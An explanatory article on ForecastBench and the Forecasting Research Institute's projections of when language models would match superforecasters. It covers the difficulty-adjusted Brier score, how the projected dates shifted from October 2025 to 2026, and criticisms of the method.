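# The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 projection that language models would match superforecasters around 2026

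## How ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters

ForecastBench is a public benchmark, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), that measures how accurately large language models predict real events. FRI publishes the models' scores next to those of skilled human forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) fitted a straight line to the scores of the best models so far and extended it until it met the human score, in November 2026. The humans answered one set of questions in July 2024, while the models keep answering new ones, so the accuracy of the projection depends on FRI's method for putting both groups' scores on one scale.

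The humans in the comparison are superforecasters, whom *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) describes as highly accurate forecasters with a record from earlier geopolitical tournaments. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research popularized the term, co-authored the paper that introduced ForecastBench.

### Questions that have no answer yet

Earlier tests of machine forecasting used questions that had already been resolved. To keep the test fair, researchers chose events that happened after a model's knowledge cut-off, the date its training data end. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) object in *ForecastBench* that such questions stop being a fair test once newer models train on later data. The cut-off is also only an estimate. Later stages of training can add newer facts, and a model may then remember an answer it seems to predict. ForecastBench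 therefore uses only questions that are still open when forecasts are due, so no training set can contain the answers.

Each round has 500 questions, split evenly between two types. Software writes one type, called dataset questions, from templates and public data series. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger, as counted by the political conflict database ACLED, will rise by at least 10% over the current month's figure by a given date. Other questions use share prices, economic statistics or facts from Wikipedia. A dataset question can have up to eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and the forecaster gives a probability for each.

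Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which are sites where people bet or forecast. One example from Manifold is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The forecaster gives a single probability for each market question. The site already has a crowd probability, usually called the market price even on sites where people forecast without betting.

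Dataset and market questions probably test somewhat different skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which reward looking up figures and working out base rates, while market questions often call for judgment about one-off events. But some market questions, such as ones about casualty counts or commodity prices, are really dataset questions in another form, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts.

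FRI averages each forecaster's results separately for market and dataset questions, then takes the unweighted mean of the two averages. By August 2026 the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset results, counting each resolution date separately. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*, using an analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, that the two groups carry equal weight, so each market question has a large effect on the human score.

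### Rounds, waiting time and leaderboards

ForecastBench opens a new round every two weeks, on a timetable that Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. FRI's system draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time for a human survey when there is one. Developers see the questions only when the due date begins, at midnight UTC, and must upload their forecasts by the end of that day. This leaves them little time to game the test or have people answer the questions.

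The earliest questions resolve within a couple of weeks, but FRI waits 50 days before ranking a model. GPT-5 entered its first round on August 31, 2025, and FRI scheduled it for the leaderboard on October 20. Bastani and colleagues explain that they need about 50 days of results to estimate a model's accuracy reliably, although by Dominus's account of FRI's stability analysis, only about 70% of the top quarter on market questions keeps its place at that point. The ranking therefore runs at least seven weeks behind the models, and a system could match the superforecasters well before the leaderboard shows it. To shorten the delay, FRI later added a preliminary ranking, which uses only dataset questions and includes a system once 225 of them have resolved.

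FRI keeps two main leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard tests models without search, other tools, extra training or the market price, to isolate how much the models themselves improve from one generation to the next. The Tournament leaderboard lets developers improve forecasts however they like, such as by giving a model tools, fine-tuning it on past questions, or combining several models into one forecast. FRI's own Tournament entries use simple prompts, but these include the market price from the day the system drew the questions. The October 2025 headline projection uses Tournament scores. FRI told Dominus in 2026 that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

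### The Brier score and the July 2024 survey

The basic measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. Suppose an event really has an 80% chance. A forecaster who reports 80% can expect to pay 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Overclaiming at 100% raises the expected cost to 0.20, and so does hedging at 60%. (Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a rescaled version, the Brier Index, on which higher is better.)

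FRI's human score comes from a survey that Karger and colleagues ran in July 2024 on 200 questions. They recruited 500 members of the public through the survey platform Prolific and Facebook advertisements. Each person had an hour to answer 20 questions, and each question received 49 answers on average. The 39 superforecasters had nine days. Each also started with 20 questions and worked alone, but about halfway through they could read and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons, and answer more questions. An average of eight superforecasters answered each question, with a minimum of three.

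ForecastBench scores both groups by their median forecast on each question. The superforecaster median is harder to beat than a typical superforecaster, because individual errors partly cancel in a median and discussion gave the group a chance to catch mistakes. The benchmark is therefore too strict a test of when a model overtakes one good human forecaster, and is closer to a test of when it overtakes a small, well-run panel.

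The best model of the time was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of 17 that the researchers tested. The mean Brier scores were:

| Forecaster, July 2024 | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

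The superforecasters' lead over both the public and the model was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly tied with the public overall, doing better on dataset questions and worse on market questions even when it could see the market price. These results date from mid-2024 and don't measure current systems. They were also partly provisional, because many market questions were still open when the paper appeared. For those questions, the researchers measured each forecast's distance from the latest crowd forecast instead of from the outcome.

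Like the models, the human forecasters had market prices to work with on market questions. Dominus found that every market question in the human set came with its price, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

### Why different question sets need an adjustment

In the 2024 survey, everyone answered the same 200 questions, so comparing plain averages was fair. The newest models share no questions with the superforecasters, so a plain average could reflect which questions each group answered as well as their skill. A forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event would score 0.25 on questions where that probability is 50%, but would have an expected score of about 0.05 where it is 95%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) attributes 62% of the variance in forecasting systems' performance on ForecastBench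 questions to question difficulty.

FRI's answer is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Murphy gives the formula, which comes from FRI's technical report on its ranking method:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Subtracting the difficulty removes the advantage of being given easier questions. Adding back the average puts the result back on the familiar scale, where always forecasting 50% scores about 0.25. Estimating the difficulty is the hard part, and FRI does it differently for the two question types.

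On market questions in the Tournament, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. If the price stood at 90% and the event did not happen, the difficulty is 0.9² = 0.81. A forecaster who answered 80% gets a Brier score of 0.64, which is bad, but subtracting the difficulty gives −0.17, a good score on a question that surprised nearly everybody. A forecaster who matched the price would get zero before FRI adds back the average. The adjusted market score therefore measures how far a forecaster beats or trails the market. Because every market question has a price, two forecasters can be compared even if they answered none of the same questions.

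Dominus calculates that on the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, their raw Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173 in the superforecasters' favor. Adding the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 on August 11, 2026, gives a score of 0.0596. That average changes as new questions resolve, so the superforecasters' published score changes even though their forecasts stay the same. Their margin over the market is also uncertain because it is based on only 57 questions. When Dominus resampled them, the 95% interval for the margin ran from −0.0354, a large lead, to −0.0016, almost none.

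FRI computes difficulty from the market price on the day forecasts are due, but the price in the prompts is ten days older. Over 3,175 questions that Dominus checked, the older price was slightly less accurate (0.0843 against 0.0767). A model that merely repeats the price in its prompt will therefore score slightly worse than the due-date price.

Dataset questions have no price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' own results with a two-way fixed effects model. The model splits every score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, write out a model of this form. Applied to Brier scores it reads:

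score of forecaster f on question q = μ + α(f) + γ(q) + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α(f) is how much worse or better than average forecaster f is on any question, γ(q) is how much harder or easier than average question q is for anyone, and ε is the remainder. The estimates of α and γ are the values that best fit all the scores.

In an invented example, Ann and Bob answer question 1 and score 0.10 and 0.15, while Bob and Cleo answer question 2 and score 0.25 and 0.30. Ann and Cleo have no question in common, and their plain scores differ by 0.20. But Bob did 0.10 worse on question 2 than on question 1, and the model attributes that 0.10 to the question's difficulty. After the adjustment, Ann is ahead of Cleo by only 0.10. The result depends on Bob's scores and on the assumption that a hard question adds the same amount to everybody's score. If question 2 were on a subject that Bob in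 particular knows nothing about, the model would overestimate the question's difficulty and rate Cleo too favorably.

On the Baseline board, FRI also uses this second method for market questions. It told Dominus that the current market price is a suitable yardstick for systems with tools, but not for models that can't look anything up.

### How well the adjustment works

FRI tested its difficulty-adjusted scores in simulations, where the true ranking of the forecasters is known. Dominus, citing the technical report, says the ranking by these scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true one (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Of two established alternatives, a peer score, which rates a forecaster relative to others on the same questions, reached 0.81, and a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast, reached 0.78. Even with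 a correlation of 0.91 across the whole field, the method could still rank two forecasters of nearly equal skill in the wrong order, which matters when language models are close to matching superforecasters.

A simulation also depends on its designers' assumptions about what makes questions hard. Dominus tested one of these on real forecasts and found that it does not quite hold. When the market's Brier score on a question rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit. Subtracting a question's full difficulty therefore overcorrects and gives too much credit to forecasters who happened to draw hard questions. Correcting for this moves the superforecasters' margin only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour. Their mix of questions was ordinary enough that the overcorrection did not inflate their score.

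That check covers the market half of the score. On dataset questions, the superforecasters of 2024 can be compared with a system of 2026 only through models that link their rounds, as Bob links Ann and Cleo. The comparison needs more than one link because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) drops a model from the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cut-off, presumably so that its outdated knowledge does not make new questions look harder than they are. Any error in one link carries over to the next. In July 2026, FRI acknowledged that its comparison relies on an extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time", and said it planned a new superforecaster round for that fall.

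## The October 2025 projection

The paper that introduced ForecastBench included an earlier prediction of when language models would catch up with superforecasters, made before FRI's October 2025 post. Karger and colleagues plotted models' Brier scores from the July 2024 comparison against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model, and fitted a straight line with compute on a logarithmic scale. On that line, ten times the compute lowers the Brier score by about 0.028, and the score reaches the superforecasters' 0.096 at 6.49 × 10²⁶ operations. The 95% interval ran from 9.69 × 10²⁵ to 8.65 × 10²⁸, a nearly 900-fold range. The correlation was barely significant (r = −0.67, p = 0.046).

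Converting the paper's compute estimate into a date requires an assumption about how fast training runs grow. In mid-2025 the compute used in the largest runs was growing about 4.9-fold a year, and xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, had used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. At that pace, starting from Grok 3, the largest model would pass the paper's central estimate in about May 2025 and the top of its interval in June 2028. By this calculation the central estimate was too early, because superforecasters still led every model on the leaderboard in October 2025.

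Extrapolating from release dates gave much later answers. In June 2025 a blogger took the only three models that had set a new record on ForecastBench and fitted a line to their scores by release date. At the time, the leaderboard offered two versions of each score. Using the version that included open questions, judged against the latest crowd forecast, the line reached the superforecasters' score in December 2028. Counting only resolved questions moved the date to May 2034, more than five years later. The blogger trusted neither line and guessed mid-2026, expecting better prompts and tools to speed up progress.

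### The line and its arithmetic

Bastani and colleagues seem to have used the same approach four months later, with newer models and the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. They fitted their line to "state-of-the-art" models, which presumably means models that beat all earlier ones when they came out, though their text doesn't define the term. The vertical axis is the adjusted score on the Tournament leaderboard. The horizontal axis is probably the release date, since they date models that way in the post.

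The superforecasters scored 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5's score was 25% worse, and that the gap of 0.020 was smaller than GPT-4.5's 0.030 improvement over GPT-4. They also compare both scores with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The superforecasters' score was 68% lower than that, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year.

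The fitted line falls by 0.016 points a year and reaches 0.081 in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The two models for which the post gives both a score and a release date allow a rough check. GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) scored 0.101, so:

improvement per year = (0.131 − 0.101) ÷ 1.92 years ≈ 0.0157

time from GPT-4.5 to parity = (0.101 − 0.081) ÷ 0.0157 ≈ 1.28 years

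That gives June 2026, five months before FRI's date. The two lines have almost the same slope, so the dates differ because FRI's line is higher. A line that falls by 0.016 a year and reaches 0.081 in November 2026 must pass through about 0.140 in March 2023 and about 0.109 in February 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 scored better than FRI's line by 0.009 and 0.008 respectively. Bastani and colleagues don't explain the difference.

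If the horizontal axis is the release date, a model good enough to match superforecasters would come out in November 2026. A model released at the start of that month would have to wait for the next round and then another 50 days, so it would not appear on the leaderboard until about the end of the year. The same delay kept GPT-5 out of the data behind the projection, in which the best score belonged to a model that was almost eight months old.

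### Why the overall date is later than both of its parts

Bastani and colleagues also fitted separate lines for the two question types:

| Questions | Best model | Improvement per year | Projected parity date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | GPT-4.5 | 0.016 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| Dataset | o3 | 0.020 | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 |
| Market | GPT-4.5 | 0.015 | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 |

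The projected date for the overall score falls five months after the later of the other two dates, not between them as one would expect from a plain average of the two scores. The post gives no reason, but a likely one is that different models led on the two question types (OpenAI's o3 on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions). The overall line follows the best single model, and a model that leads on only one type scores worse overall than the average of the two leaders' scores.

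Language models could match the superforecasters on each question type without any single model matching them overall. Suppose the superforecasters score 0.10 on dataset questions and 0.06 on market questions, for an overall score of 0.08. Model A scores 0.10 on both types, and model B scores 0.14 on dataset questions and 0.06 on market questions. Model A matches the superforecasters on dataset questions and model B matches them on market questions, but both models average 0.10 overall, which is 0.02 worse than the superforecasters.

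The published slopes fit this explanation. If one series of models had led on both question types, the overall line would be the average of the dataset and market lines. It would fall by 0.0175 a year and reach the superforecasters' level around the start of May 2026. FRI's overall line falls more slowly and reaches that level about six months later. On this reading, the delay is the time developers need to produce one system that is good at both kinds of question. The Tournament rules let a developer avoid this delay by sending dataset questions to one model and market questions to another.

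### What the interval leaves out

The 95% interval runs from 11 months before the central date to 14 months after it. An interval is normally somewhat lopsided when the date comes from dividing a gap by a rate. Closing a gap of 0.020 takes 15 months at 0.016 a year. If the true rate is 0.004 higher, it takes three months less, but if the rate is 0.004 lower, it takes five months more.

The projection assumes that progress will stay linear. When FRI updated it in March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that such intervals reflect uncertainty about the linear fit, not about whether progress will stay linear. They added that the trend rests on a small number of models over roughly two years. Bastani and colleagues had warned in October that the linear trend might break down near the human level because "the last mile might prove hardest".

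The models' rate of improvement must eventually slow. At 0.016 a year, their score would go from the superforecasters' 0.081 to zero in about five years, and a score of zero means knowing the outcome of every question in advance. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' remaining error is avoidable, or whether the slowdown will come before models reach 0.081. If it does, they could match superforecasters well after the projected interval. Progress could also speed up, in which case they would do so earlier than projected.

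The interval estimates when the fitted line crosses the superforecasters' score, which is not quite the same as when a model will first beat them. For example, the interval for market questions begins in March 2025, seven months before the post came out, although no model on the leaderboard had yet matched the superforecasters on those questions.

The human score is an estimate. Karger and colleagues gave the superforecasters' unadjusted 2024 score a 95% interval of 0.076 to 0.116. Part of that spread comes from which questions were in the survey, and the difficulty adjustment should remove some of it. But an error of 0.005 in the human score would move the projected crossing date by almost four months. Judging by Kučinskas and colleagues' description, the projection's published interval does not seem to account for such an error.

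GPT-4.5 came out seven months after the superforecasters' survey, so the model and the superforecasters answered no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues list this as a limitation and say the comparison is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Good Judgment raised the same point in April 2026, though it called the difficulty adjustment a serious attempt to deal with the problem.

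The effect on the projection depends on the kind of error the adjustment makes. If it lowers every model's score too much by the same amount, the trend line is too low everywhere, and the projected crossing comes too early by a fixed amount. An error that grows with each new round would be worse, because it would change the slope. If that error lowered scores by a further 0.004 each year, a quarter of the apparent progress would come from the adjustment.

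### GPT-4.5 and the market price

GPT-4.5 led on market questions even though several newer models had joined the benchmark since its release. Bastani and colleagues found that it led because it was more or less repeating the market price in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. On 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the market's figure, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Several other models also roughly copied the market price.

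Copying the market price is a sensible strategy for a model without search, because market prices are usually accurate. But it means that half of the best model's overall score mostly measured how well people on Polymarket or Metaculus forecast. A model that only copies the price also can't become more accurate than the price. The superforecasters did better than the price, and on Dominus's figures such a model would trail them by about 0.025 on market questions (0.0173 for their lead over the due-date price, plus 0.0076 because the price in the prompts is older). To match them overall, it would have to beat them by the same amount on dataset questions.

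Dominus also measured how much the price helps. FRI runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. Across 30 such runs, seeing the price raised the typical market score by almost 16 points on the Brier Index. Without the price, these models scored 51.5, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have earned by submitting the price unchanged, so on average their adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse. GPT-4.5 may have come first in October 2025 largely because it left the price unchanged.

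Bastani and colleagues argue that the Baseline leaderboard, where models don't see market prices, "tells the real story on market questions". The best models were improving by 0.036 points a year on that leaderboard, more than twice the Tournament rate of 0.015. This is good evidence that the models were getting better at judging events for themselves, but it does not show that the Tournament trend line was too pessimistic. Models without prices start from a much worse score and have more room to improve, and the Baseline leaderboard adjusts market questions for difficulty in a different way. A model could improve quickly on it for years before its own judgment added any information beyond the market price.

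The March 2026 date for market questions is the weakest of the three projections because it has the widest interval, at almost four years, and extends a trend that came partly from models learning to copy market prices. To pass the superforecasters, a model would have to identify when the market price is wrong, and GPT-4.5's score is almost no evidence of that ability.

### Better tools and a crowd of forecasters

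Some of the caveats suggest an earlier date. In 2025, FRI tested models with simple prompts and no access to news. Bastani and colleagues expected better prompting, fine-tuning or live information to improve the scores, so the trend line may have shown what FRI's setup could do rather than the best that anyone could build.

A system from the following month seemed to support this. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that when the system's developers ran it on the July 2024 questions, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such results, gives Brier scores of 0.108 for the system and 0.111 for the superforecaster median over two ForecastBench rounds. The superforecasters had answered the same questions, so this comparison needs no chain of intermediate models. Taken at face value, it puts parity in November 2025, a month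 before FRI's interval begins.

The questions had already resolved when the system ran, so a web search could turn up an article written after the event. The developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. Even that small share could matter, because the system's lead was only 0.003 and a leaked answer can turn a middling forecast into a nearly perfect one. The developers also ran a live test on 64 open markets in August 2025, but it compared the system with market prices, not superforecasters, and they said it was too small to show which was more accurate. The retrospective result makes an early date more plausible, but it's much weaker evidence than forecasts made before the outcomes were known.

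Another objection came from aog, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who wrote on the day the post appeared that Bastani and colleagues had compared a single model with the median of a crowd. Aog thought it would be fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute had not replied in the thread by July 2026.

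The projected date would be earlier than November 2026 if models were compared with a typical superforecaster. The post doesn't include scores for individual superforecasters, so it's hard to say how much earlier.

The other comparison that aog suggested, between a crowd of models and a crowd of people, had a partial precedent. In 2024 Karger and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each with three prompts written by superforecasters, to get nine forecasts per question. They averaged these in three ways, but none of the results made the top ten, so combining models did not close the gap at that time.

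Good Judgment thinks the human score understates what superforecasters can do. It argues that the 2024 survey gave them too many questions in too little time and did not let them work in teams, which is how they do best. The claim about teams is overstated, since the superforecasters could discuss questions in the second half of the survey. But a longer exercise with established teams might well have produced a better score. At the fitted rate, each 0.01 improvement in the human score would delay the projected date by seven or eight months.

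### Nate Silver against Tyler Cowen

Bastani and colleagues framed their result as the answer to a disagreement between the statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen. It began in July 2024 on Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, in the episode *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)*. Cowen asked how long it would take for an AI to be as good as one of Tetlock's superforecasters. He guessed three or four years, perhaps only two, while Silver said 15 or 20.

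Cowen and Silver returned to the question a year later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025). Cowen remembered Silver's forecast as "at least 10 to 15 years", and Silver said that was still about right. Cowen's own estimate was now one to two years. He noted that AI had just reached gold-medal level at the Math Olympiad, and described superforecasters as people with good methods and discipline, "not Einsteins". He thought GPT-5, which was about to come out, might already match them if five superforecasters wrote it a five-page prompt.

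Silver answered that, unlike a math problem, the world keeps changing. He said language models were very bad at poker, where a player has to adapt quickly to what opponents do. He also doubted that anyone could pass on good judgment by describing it, and compared this to his own attempts to learn about art from his partner, who has a better eye for it.

FRI judged that Cowen was "closer to the mark". His estimate of one to two years, counted from July 2025, gives a range of July 2026 to July 2027, which includes the projected date of November 2026. Tetlock had privately told Cowen that FRI's best guess was "probably sometime in 2026", according to *From the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen writes. FRI's test was also stricter than the one the two men had discussed, because Cowen had asked about matching one superforecaster and FRI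 used the median of a group.

The case against Silver's estimate doesn't depend much on the details of the fit. For even his shorter figure to be right, models would have to take until July 2035 to close the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters, improving by about 0.002 a year, an eighth of the fitted rate. Bastani and colleagues slightly overstate how soon models could close the gap when they include the case where progress "slows or plateaus", since a real plateau would leave the gap where it was. But if progress had slowed by half from October 2025 onward, the projected date would have moved only to around the end of 2027.

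Silver's argument about changing situations is harder to settle with this benchmark. ForecastBench gives forecasters ready-made yes-or-no questions, and they answer each round once, without having to revise their forecasts as events unfold. Bastani and colleagues accept that superforecasters may keep an advantage on more complex questions.

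## How the projected date moved between January and April 2026

FRI published new projected parity dates in January and March 2026. In January, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, projected November 2026, the same date FRI had projected in October. A thread FRI posted on January 8 gave October 2026. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues gave two later dates, one for the Brier score and one for a new scale, the Brier Index.

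| FRI's update | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Projected parity date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| January 2026 | about 0.085 | 0.102 | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 |
| March 2026, Brier score | 0.086 | 0.103 | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 |
| March 2026, Brier Index | 70.6% | 67.9% | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 |

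The January superforecaster score is the best AI score minus FRI's published gap of 0.017. Both groups' scores seem to get worse over the winter, although the superforecasters made no new forecasts and the best AI systems were newer. This is probably because the average question difficulty, which FRI adds to every score, changed. The gap between the two groups' scores on the same day is more informative. It shrank from 0.020 in October to 0.017 in January, and was still 0.017 in March.

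### The first outside entries

FRI opened the benchmark to outside developers in October 2025, and participants included xAI, Lightning Rod, Mantic and the forecasting company Cassi. By January, an early preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from Cassi were tied for second place behind the superforecasters. Both ranked ahead of FRI's own runs of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

xAI did very little to its model. It gave Grok the question and its standard tools (web search, search of posts on X, and a Python environment for calculations), generated eight forecasts and averaged them. Cassi built a longer pipeline. Its system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts (o3 and GPT-5 in this run), and another model reads their reasoning and settles on a final probability.

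On market questions, Cassi's system also compares its answer with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the score by nearly 0.01, more than half the remaining gap between the system and the superforecasters. Cassi's position therefore came partly from the market's accuracy, as GPT-4.5's had in October.

In these entries, better tools improved the scores, as FRI had expected, but the projected date did not change. FRI's October trend line was about 0.017 above the superforecasters' score in October 2025, 13 months before the projected crossing. xAI's Grok preview, run that month, was also 0.017 above it. The best outside entries had landed almost exactly on a trend based on FRI's simple runs.

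Bastani and colleagues measured an improvement of 0.015 over a year, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024, 0.117) to the Grok preview (0.102). But Claude had no access to news, while Grok could search the web and averaged eight attempts, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Some of the improvement must have come from the tools and the averaging, and the gain from adding web search can't be repeated. If the underlying models were improving by less than 0.015 a year, the trend line projected too much improvement for the following year.

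The January post also gave separate dates for dataset and market questions. The dataset date stayed at June 2026, while the market date moved from March to August 2026. Bastani and colleagues don't say why, though the earlier market date depended heavily on GPT-4.5 copying market prices.

### The unexplained slip in March

Between January and March 2026, the date projected from the Brier score alone moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Kučinskas and colleagues call March 2027 the "previous" estimate and don't mention the January one, so they give no reason for the change.

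The performance of the leading AI systems doesn't explain the shift in the projected date. The same two systems still led all the other AI entries, and their gap with superforecasters was the same. The rate of improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the Grok preview hadn't slowed either. Kučinskas and colleagues estimate it at 2.4 points a year on the new index, or about 0.016 a year on the Brier score. At that rate, the gap would close around the end of 2026.

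The rest of the fit must have changed. Raising the whole line by about 0.005 would delay the crossing by four months, as would making it somewhat flatter. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were due to join the leaderboard in late February, but neither took the lead, so they probably weren't included in the trend line, which tracks record-setting models. Newly resolved questions are a more likely cause, because they change older models' scores too. With so few models on the line, a small change to one or two scores could move the date by months.

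### The Brier Index and two more months

Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the new scale because Brier scores, being in squared units, are hard to read. The index takes the square root and turns the scale around, so that higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The superforecasters' score of 0.086 has a square root of about 0.293, which gives an index of about 70.7%. FRI's figure is 70.6%, presumably because it starts from an unrounded score. A forecaster who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't would get the same index. The index is not the share of questions a forecaster gets right, because someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side every time and still have an index of only 51%.

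The index can reward exaggerated forecasts, although Kučinskas and colleagues claim that, like the Brier score, it always rewards honest probabilities. A reader rightly questioned this claim under the post. On a single question, the index depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome. If an event has an 80% chance, an honest forecast of 80% has an expected index of 68, while a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 80. Over hundreds of questions this incentive almost disappears, so it matters little on the leaderboard. The index and the Brier score also produce the same ranking.

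The projected date isn't the same, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Take an invented series of models whose Brier score improves by exactly 0.015 a year:

| Year | Brier score | Brier Index | Gain in index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.130 | 63.9 | – |
| 1 | 0.115 | 66.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 68.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 70.8 | 2.5 |

Equal steps in the Brier score become growing steps in the index. Suppose an analyst in year 2 estimates when the models will reach 0.085. Extending a line through the Brier scores gives the right answer, one more year. If the analyst extends a line through the index values instead, the estimate is about six weeks too late, because the models need 2.5 more points and the average gain so far is 2.2 points a year.

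The same effect moved FRI's date from March to May 2027. Kučinskas and colleagues call the shift an artifact of the modeling, and say they have no strong evidence that progress is closer to linear on one scale than on the other. The choice of scale is therefore a further source of error that neither published interval accounts for.

### The April standings and a drifting scale

In April 2026 superforecasters still ranked first overall, and Good Judgment reported that they led on both question types. On market questions they scored 80.3 on the Brier Index against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. Good Judgment converted these scores to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger.

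AI had done better on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind models scored above the superforecaster median there in March, but by mid-April three had dropped below it as more questions resolved. Good Judgment called the earlier result noise in a small sample. That is a fair objection to announcing parity in March, but models that cross the superforecaster median in both directions within weeks can't be far from it.

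Good Judgment also complained that developers now know the templates and data sources behind the benchmark's dataset questions and can practice on them, which it compared to an open-book exam. The comparison goes too far, since the answers don't exist when forecasts are due, but practice could raise dataset scores without making a system better at anything else. Good Judgment also said that even its basic client orders get at least 16 superforecasters per question, reviewers who challenge the forecast, and a chance to update it. The 2024 survey averaged eight superforecasters per question and had no later updates.

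The April scores are correct for April, but nobody can compare them with scores from another month. By August the superforecasters' market score had fallen from 80.3 to 75.6 without any change in their forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the formula for the published market score:

market score = (1 − √(C + a)) × 100

Here a is how far the forecaster's Brier score is above or below the market's, and C is the average difficulty of all resolved market questions. For the superforecasters, a is −0.0173, which hardly changes. C is the same for everyone on a given day, and it rose by 36.9% between April and August, from about 0.056 to 0.077. The superforecasters' score was therefore:

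April: (1 − √(0.0562 − 0.0173)) × 100 ≈ 80.3

August: (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 ≈ 75.6

The same calculation for April's best AI system, which scored 75.8, gives an a of about +0.002, slightly worse than the market price. With August's value of C, the same performance would score about 71.8. Comparing its April score directly with the superforecasters' August score of 75.6 would therefore make AI appear, wrongly, to have already been ahead in April.

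Gaps measured in index points also change. The superforecasters' lead over the market price shrank from 3.99 index points in April to 3.34 in August, although the difference in Brier scores stayed at 0.0173. Good Judgment's description of the AI's error as "50% larger" also depends on C. With August's C, the same two performances would give Brier scores of about 0.060 and 0.079, so the AI's error would be only a third larger, but the difference between the scores would still be about 0.02.

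Dominus found that the leaderboard's data file switched from Brier scores to index values on March 4, 2026, without changing the column names. A chart of scores over time has to start after that date or convert the earlier figures, and even then it will show the drift in C.

### What forecasters expected

FRI also asked people when AI would pass the superforecasters. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and FRI published the fifth wave on February 23, 2026. In the results quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

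All three dates are later than November 2027, the end of the 95% interval for FRI's January projection. The typical respondent in each group expected slower progress than the straight line implied. One superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI because it takes excellent calibration and knowing when not to be confident.

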